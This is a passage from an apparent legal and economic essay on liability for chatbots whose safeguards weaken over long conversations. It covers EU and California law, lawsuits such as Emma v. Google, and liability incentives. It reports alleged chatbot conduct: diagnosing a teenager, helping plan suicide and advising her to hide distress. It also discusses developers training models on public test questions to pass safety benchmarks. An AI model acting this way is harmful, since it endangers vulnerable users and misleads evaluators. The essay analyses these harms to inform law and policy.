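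The court may reduce her award for her own fault, but not because a third party contributed to the harm. If a psychiatrist ignored an alert, the companies would still owe her the same amount. Terms of use can't limit their liability to her either.

The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the deployer's app or from the deployer's instructions. That defence would apply to the version of Mara's case in which the deployer had instructed the model never to contradict a user. It should fail if the model drifted just as badly without that instruction.

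### Which products, and in which countries

The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December and kept the old law only for those marketed before that date, so neither law applied to a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

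The new directive would not have covered any of the deaths in the American suits, and its start date will cause disputes for years. A chatbot launched in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, unless a later update is a "substantial modification" that legally makes it a new product. Where safety rules set no threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A small adjustment to the model's tone might not qualify. Plaintiffs will argue that each new model is a new product even if the app keeps its name, and courts will have to decide.

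Many countries are also late. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the law passed that day and was published on 27 October. According to the same blog, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

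The delay matters to plaintiffs because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. If Mara lived in a country that missed the deadline, she would have to sue under its old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws will differ even after that. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps undiscoverability as a defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed making the presumption in complex cases easier to invoke, but it is unclear whether the directive allows this.

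The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue over carelessness instead of a defective product, but withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems directly, is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to incidents involving AI agents, not to chatbot conversations. Mara does not need the directive because she has a recognised injury, but it would have been more useful to someone with a large financial loss and no diagnosis.

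### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to operators, meaning companies that make a companion chatbot available to people in California. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that a companion chatbot gives humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many interactions. Chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, a general-purpose app like Mara's could qualify even if its deployer never advertised it as a friend. A developer that only licensed the model to the deployer probably isn't an operator.

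An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. The operator must also tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made.

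The law doesn't specify how well the protocol has to work late in a conversation. If a chatbot gives the right crisis line at message 20 but helps the user plan self-harm at message 390, a plaintiff would argue that a protocol that stops working doesn't count as one for *preventing* such content. The operator would reply that it had to adopt and publish a reasonable protocol, not guarantee every answer. The plaintiff's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the operator's is plausible.

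An injured person can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*. The statute's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so an operator that sends every reminder on time can still face a claim for defective design.

SB 243 would do little for Mara in California because she is an adult, she knew she was typing to software, and her question about antidepressants didn't mention suicide. The bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 to protect children online may come closer to addressing drift, because they include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

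### A statutory claim in *Emma v. Google*

In November 2026, the parents of Emma, a 13-year-old girl, added a claim under SB 243 to the usual product claims. Their account comes from *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by their lawyers at EdTech Law Center, and no court has tested it. Emma began using Google's Gemini heavily in December 2025, through a search feature on her school laptop. She had no history of mental illness, but over the following months the chatbot allegedly diagnosed her with several severe disorders. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. It allegedly helped her plan her suicide and advised her on hiding her distress from her family. The school's monitoring software sent an alert that reached a former counsellor, who warned her parents in time.

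The family is suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraudulent concealment and infliction of emotional distress. The statutory claim adds specific duties that don't depend on whether Gemini is a product or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Google broke the law if it had no adequate crisis protocol or sent no reminders to a user it knew was a child.

It may also be worth a lot of money. Suppose Emma used the chatbot for six hours without a break on each of 60 days and received no reminders. Google would have missed two reminders a day, or 120 in all, and at $1,000 each it would owe $120,000 even if she had no medical bills. But she would have to show that she was injured as a result of the violations, and a court might count all the missed reminders as one violation.

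Google will probably argue first that an AI search feature isn't a companion chatbot. The family can point to the months of personal conversation as proof of what the feature could do. SB 243 also took effect about a month after Emma's heavy use began, so only the design, warning and other general claims can cover those first weeks.

Her lawyers also cite outside tests that they say found the model Google released that December to be its most dangerous yet for young people. If the model did badly in short tests, the design claim is stronger, but the case is a weaker example of drift. The chat log should show whether the answers got worse, but according to the complaint, Google withholds full transcripts from student accounts while giving them to ordinary users.

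### AB 316 and the autonomous machine

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, also in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mara's developer couldn't tell jurors that the model wrote message 390 by itself and that no employee had chosen the words.

The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could argue that Mara would have stopped taking her pills anyway, that the deployer's instructions produced the reply, or that her experts had failed to link the reply to a design choice. AB 316 stops the developer from blaming the chatbot itself, but Mara still has to prove a defect and its effect on her.

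### Proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified or deliberately misused a system. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle whether AI systems are products, which Judge Conway decided only in part. A company could still raise the First Amendment, and Mara would still have to prove that drift was a defect. Congress doesn't appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

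Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a more recent bipartisan push to make both makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable when someone misuses it. The senators were concerned mainly with cyberattacks by AI agents, so their proposal may not help a person hurt by a conversation.

Other politicians want federal law to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft a federal replacement, with an exception for child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and no general preemption law appears to have passed by early December 2026. If Congress passed one with that exception, SB 243's rules for minors would be more likely to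 survive than AB 316. The effect on Mara's ordinary product claims would depend on that law's wording, as it did for the patients' claims in *Lohr* and *Riegel*.

### Suits by the states

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other attorneys general sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida's suit includes product liability counts and is back in state court. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of any of these suits.

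A state can sue over conduct that is hard to challenge in a private suit. In a typical deception case, it must prove that the company misled consumers, but not that a particular conversation made a particular person ill. Many private claims are weakest on that question of causation. A state can also seek penalties for each violation and an order that changes the product for everyone. An arbitration clause in the terms of use doesn't bind the state, which never agreed to them. Attorneys general can usually demand documents before they sue, so they may be the first outsiders to see how often a chatbot's safeguards fail after several hundred messages.

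Deception claims are limited because they depend on what the company told the public. OpenAI's August 2025 statement made it harder to accuse the company of hiding the problem from later users, though few of them will have read it. A company that fully disclosed the problem but didn't fix it might defeat a deception claim and still lose a design defect claim. Penalties also generally go to the state, so Mara would have to bring her own suit to recover her hospital bills.

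## How liability rules change what developers do about long conversations

A rule that makes a developer pay for Mara's injury may also protect the next user, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Economists judge liability rules mainly by this effect. They favor the rule that minimizes the combined cost of injuries and precautions, including users' loss of things they valued.

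### A developer with three choices

The usual starting point is a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the resulting loss. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a $25 guard on a chainsaw, which is worth adding if it reduces expected accident losses by $100.

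The formula weighs the cost of a precaution, not the value of the whole product. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions many developers' argument that AI is so useful that even large risks are small by comparison. But users would still have the chatbot if its developer added a monitor for long conversations.

Suppose a developer can do nothing, run a monitor that steps in when replies become less careful, or end every thread at 50 messages. The figures below are invented and cover one year. Each injury costs the victim $50,000, and the 50-message limit costs the developer money mostly because annoyed users cancel their subscriptions.

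| | No safeguard | Monitor | Cap on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Injuries | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Harm to users | $5 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |
| Developer pays, no liability | $0 | $1 million | $4 million |
| Developer pays, negligence | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
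| Developer pays, strict liability | $5 million | $3 million | $4.5 million |

The monitor gives the lowest combined cost of precautions and injuries. A developer that faces no liability adopts neither the monitor nor the cap, unless the injuries drive users away. Under negligence, a developer is careless if it leaves out the monitor, which costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm. It isn't careless to leave out the cap, because moving from the monitor to the cap costs another $3 million and prevents only another $1.5 million of harm. The developer therefore runs the monitor and owes nothing to the 40 people who are still injured.

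Under strict liability the developer also pays those 40 people, so it bears the total cost to everyone and again chooses the monitor. The two rules lead to the same safeguard and differ only in who bears the remaining $2 million. If the average injury cost more than $100,000, the developer would choose the cap under either rule.

The last row assumes that the developer pays for every injury its chatbot causes. American law rarely applies so strict a rule to product designs, though *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers a truly strict rule a viable option for AI.

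### When negligence and strict liability lead to different choices

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for the accidents he still causes, so he may go for a drive on a whim even though each extra mile endangers pedestrians. Under strict liability, he owes damages for those accidents too, so he has a reason to consider how much he drives as well as how carefully.

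The amount of conversation matters for a chatbot as miles driven do for a car. Suppose the developer already runs the monitor and is considering a cheap unlimited plan that encourages people to talk for longer. The extra conversation would be worth $1.5 million to users, all of which the developer would collect, and would cause 40 more injuries costing $2 million. A developer that faces only negligence claims would launch the plan, while a strictly liable one would not. Courts could reduce this difference by asking whether encouraging longer use was itself negligent, but jurors would find a price harder to judge than a missing monitor.

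Shavell also considers victims who are the seller's own customers. If diners knew each restaurant's exact risk of food poisoning, restaurants would take proper care under any rule, because diners would avoid the dirty ones. If diners know only the average risk, a cleaner restaurant gains nothing from its extra care unless the law makes restaurants liable. Mara is in a worse position than those diners, since she didn't even know that her chatbot would become less careful.

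Strict liability corrects for such mistakes by adding the cost of injuries to the price. Shavell recognises an exception for losses that money can't compensate, such as death, and many of the current suits concern deaths. The correction is also weak for free chatbots, because they have no price to raise.

His model assumes a legal system that costs nothing to run, but many injured users will never sue. If each victim has only a one-in-four chance of collecting damages, a developer with no safeguard expects to pay $1.25 million under either rule. Under negligence it still buys the monitor for $1 million, because the monitor frees it from liability. Under strict liability the monitor costs $1 million plus $0.5 million in expected damages, so the developer does nothing. Strict liability can therefore lead to less care than negligence when few victims collect. In practice, though, plaintiffs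 have more to prove in negligence and would probably collect less often. If the chance of collecting were one in ten, neither rule would lead the developer to buy the monitor.

### When one company makes the model and another runs the app

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to companies that build AI products together. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, and if several companies can reduce it, each should bear some liability. In Mara's case, that supports holding both companies liable, since the developer can retrain the model and the deployer can limit the thread.

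*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar market. A model provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates fees with several competing companies, which can add their own safety training. The provider may spend too little because the fees don't return the full value of its safety work. Making the provider liable for accidents leads to similar results, so whom to sue may matter less than lawyers expect where the companies can bargain.

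That conclusion depends on accidents costing the companies money, as they do in Tsoy's model through lost reputation or penalties. An injury like Mara's may cost them nothing unless she sues. Bargaining also works badly if the deployer can't tell how the model behaves after 400 messages. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety increases investment, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

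### Tests and logs that become evidence

A developer that looks for drift creates evidence against itself. Suppose the developer in the table could test 400-message conversations for $300,000. If it doesn't test, plaintiffs can prove little about the danger and win one case in ten, so the developer expects to pay $0.5 million. If it tests and finds the problem, it can add the monitor, for a total of $1.3 million, or ignore the result. If it ignores the result, it loses half the cases because jurors see the test report, and it pays $2.8 million including the test. Not testing is therefore the cheapest choice for the developer, although the test and monitor would prevent $3 million of harm.

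*Operational Agency* (2026) cites legal authority that treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, so skipping a test may not protect a developer. But the plaintiff then has to show what the test would have found. Actual knowledge also increases the risk of punitive damages, as the 1998 memo about the heart monitor's software bug probably did for Edwards. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a test that its engineers want to run.

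Logs create a similar conflict. A developer needs them to find out which conversations went wrong, but *Operational Agency* argues that having safety logs creates a duty to act on them. It compares them to the radios that made tugboat operators responsible for hearing weather warnings. A company could avoid that duty by deleting conversations quickly and describing this as privacy protection, which it would be for some users. Deletion could also weaken the company's defense, since OpenAI could point to more than 100 referrals in Adam Raine's conversations only because it had a record of them.

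### Cutting off people who benefit

In the table, the developer bears the whole $4 million cost of the cap. Suppose instead that most annoyed users stay because they have nowhere better to go, so the developer bears only $0.5 million and users bear the rest. The cap then costs the developer $0.5 million under negligence and $1 million under strict liability. Under either rule, the cap now costs the developer less than the monitor does, although the monitor is still better overall.

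Liability is lopsided because an injured user can sue, but someone who loses a comforting conversation usually can't. As free-speech advocates fear, a developer may then refuse whole subjects or end conversations at the first sign of distress. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons details from teenagers even when they show no violent intent, and that OpenAI can end chats fixated on violence. That may be sensible for weapons, but the same approach to medication would have denied Mara the good advice in message 20.

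A new safeguard can also expose its developer to lawsuits. A Cato Institute article on product liability points out that novel products may be safer overall but pose new kinds of risk, so a law that is harsher on unfamiliar risks discourages those products. A developer might hesitate to add safety summaries, for example, because a wrong summary could hurt someone. Courts can limit this problem by weighing the injuries a safeguard prevents against those it causes, and by counting abruptly cutting off a conversation as a danger.

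Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) warns that plaintiffs will use the same design theories against small websites. It argues that endless scrolling would be harmless if every video showed paint drying, so the real complaint is about content made by other people. This argument is weaker for chatbots, because the developer's own software generates the harmful content. But the concern about small companies still applies, since a start-up may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win.

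### Passing a test instead of taking care

If a court or regulator accepts a fixed test as proof of care, developers will train their models to pass it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for harmful chatbot behaviour, reports that four of the models it covers came out after its opening questions became public, so their developers could have trained on those questions. Most of its scores come from a model's first reply. The paper notes that many harmful behaviours begin later, and it adds 229 conversations of two to five turns. A model could do well on all of these tests and still harm a user at message 390.

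Improving a chatbot's score on one problem can make another problem worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) suggests that making a chatbot more empathetic could reduce replies that openly enable harm but increase emotional dependence. A developer judged only on those replies would have no reason to measure dependence. Good tests should include conversations that developers can't see in advance and that change regularly. Passing them should count as evidence that the developer took care, but not as proof.

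### Whether a popular product needs liability at all

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. Buyers already avoid products with a bad reputation, regulators set safety standards, and insurance pays many of the victims' bills, so the benefit of liability is only what it adds to these. Polinsky and Shavell report that legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim.

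Some studies have found that product liability adds little safety. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accident rates fell no faster than before. Suits over a childhood vaccine increased from about two a year to 217 without a change in the vaccine's safety. A study of cars from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect on deaths. Its case studies, including one of the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, attributed safety improvements mainly to reputation and regulators, though liability may have made some improvements come sooner.

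Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that a few inconclusive studies can't justify abolishing a body of law. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products, and pilots who buy planes have an obvious interest in safety. Markets react slowly, so a defect may hurt many people before buyers hear of it. Regulators have small budgets and depend on companies for information. Lawsuits can also uncover the facts that later alarm buyers and regulators, so reputation and regulation might work less well without lawsuits.

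They also argue that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker accountable, whatever the effect on incentives, and that Polinsky and Shavell leave this out of their calculation. On this view, Mara would have a claim even if her suit didn't change any chatbot.

For drift, Goldberg and Zipursky have the better case, partly because Polinsky and Shavell concede that markets may fail when a harm is infrequent or hard to trace to its source. Harm from drift is hard to trace because each user sees only one conversation and often has an earlier illness that seems to explain the injury. Regulation is also limited, since the FDA treats most chatbots as outside its rules and California's SB 243 doesn't say how well safeguards must work late in a conversation. Polinsky and Shavell also find the case for liability stronger when the victim is a stranger to the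 company, as Suzanne Adams was.

Hiring experts to replay months of messages will be expensive, which is a reason to prefer rules that make defects cheaper to prove.

### What companies changed after they were sued

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and the company published its statement about long conversations the same day. On 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and described plans to route sensitive conversations to a more careful model (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It announced the controls on 29 September (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). On 27 October, OpenAI reported that an update had led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its standards.

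OpenAI made more changes after the San Francisco court coordinated the California suits in February 2026. In the post that mentioned the coordination, it also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. On 7 May it launched Trusted Contact, the option for adults that it had promised earlier. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), OpenAI released a version for teenagers on 18 August, with a nudge to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Character.AI went further in October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, when it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats.

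These dates don't prove that the suits caused the changes. OpenAI wrote on 2 September that the work had "already been underway", and that it had consulted physicians over the past year. On 4 August, three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI had already said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal wasn't to hold users' attention. The suits also coincided with newspaper stories, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots and California's work on SB 243. Any of these, or better models, could have led to the same changes.

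The suits may have affected when OpenAI acted more than what it did. In its August statement, OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so immediately. It was referring to people in crisis, not to litigation, though the two are hard to separate when a case becomes public through a complaint. Internal emails and schedules from the coordinated proceeding would be much better evidence of the suits' effect, as would a comparison with similar companies that nobody sued.

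The changes a developer makes after being sued may also fail to make the product safe. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in October and found that it failed in five key areas. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be most useful on this question if it gave failure rates by conversation length.

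### Insurers who exclude AI

Insurance can extend the influence of liability to companies that never expect to be sued. An insurer that covered injuries from chatbots would want to see tests of long conversations, and could charge less to a deployer that monitored them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the scope of liability determines how much insurers can regulate this way, and that no-fault liability generally complements their efforts.

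Many insurers are preparing to avoid covering the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American business liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three, including one that removes general coverage for bodily injury "arising out of" generative AI and another that does the same for product liability coverage. An insurance lawyer told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

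Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, writes that insurers are nervous because they have few past losses on which to base prices, and because one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. Drift could produce claims on that scale, since a single update can make a model more agreeable in millions of conversations. Lyons compares the AI exclusions to those that insurers wrote for hacking some twenty years ago, which came with a booming market in separate cyber policies. A similar market could develop for AI policies.

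Until it does, the exclusions may weaken the incentive to be careful, particularly for small deployers. A company with only $1 million to lose has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a monitor, even if it expects to cause $5 million of harm, because bankruptcy limits what it can pay. Victims would then have to rely on the developer.

The wording will also cause disputes. Mara's deployer could tell its insurer that her injury arose from a missing alert, an ordinary app design mistake. The insurer would reply that generative AI wrote message 390, and would probably have the better argument if the court read "arising out of" broadly. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

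### Four ways to reward testing

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI companies. They want the law to encourage investment in specific safety mechanisms. Lawmakers could do that for drift in at least four ways.

A regulator could require each developer to test its chatbot in conversations as long as its heaviest users have, with memory on, and to report the results by conversation length. In the testing example, the developer saves $0.8 million by not testing, so the expected penalty for not testing would have to exceed that. The duty wouldn't require the developer to fix anything, but leaving a problem unfixed after a bad result would be expensive. The main weakness is that someone has to check that developers run and report the tests honestly.

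If a developer had no tests at realistic length, a court could presume that the design was defective unless the developer proved otherwise. If this raised the plaintiffs' success rate from one in ten to six in ten, not testing would cost the developer $3 million instead of $0.5 million, and it would prefer to pay $1.3 million for the test and the monitor. Any success rate above 26 per cent would be enough to make testing and monitoring the less expensive choice. The presumption would not require a new agency, and it would help most in states where the plaintiff has to prove that a safer design existed. It would do little if hardly anyone sued.

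*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that fault-based rules work best when a court can reconstruct what happened between the user and the AI system, and that strict liability serves victims better when that evidence is unavailable. A company should therefore have to keep the conversation, the model version, the standing instructions and the contents of memory for as long as a user can normally sue. If it lost these records, the court could presume that they would have supported the user. Keeping them puts privacy at risk, because they contain some of the most personal things people write. Users should be able to download their log and then have the company delete its copy.

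A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. If those conditions included good results on tests of safety over long conversations, developers would have a reason to test, because a good result would give them a defence. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, takes a related approach. It would give developers immunity if they publish details of their models and a professional uses the product. It wouldn't cover Mara's app, which no professional used.

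A safe harbour is dangerous if the test it requires is weak. If passing a 50-message test gave complete immunity, the developer in the example would spend $300,000 on the test, skip the monitor and leave all 100 victims without compensation. Device approval based on short tests can have the same effect. A better safe harbour would protect the developer only from punitive damages, only for the model version and conversation lengths it had tested, and only until it learned of a problem.

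The presumption and the duty to keep logs would work well together, because the presumption gives developers a financial reason to test and the logs let them prove that a particular conversation stayed safe. Lawmakers could add a limited safe harbour later, once researchers have tests that predict how chatbots behave with real users after several hundred messages.
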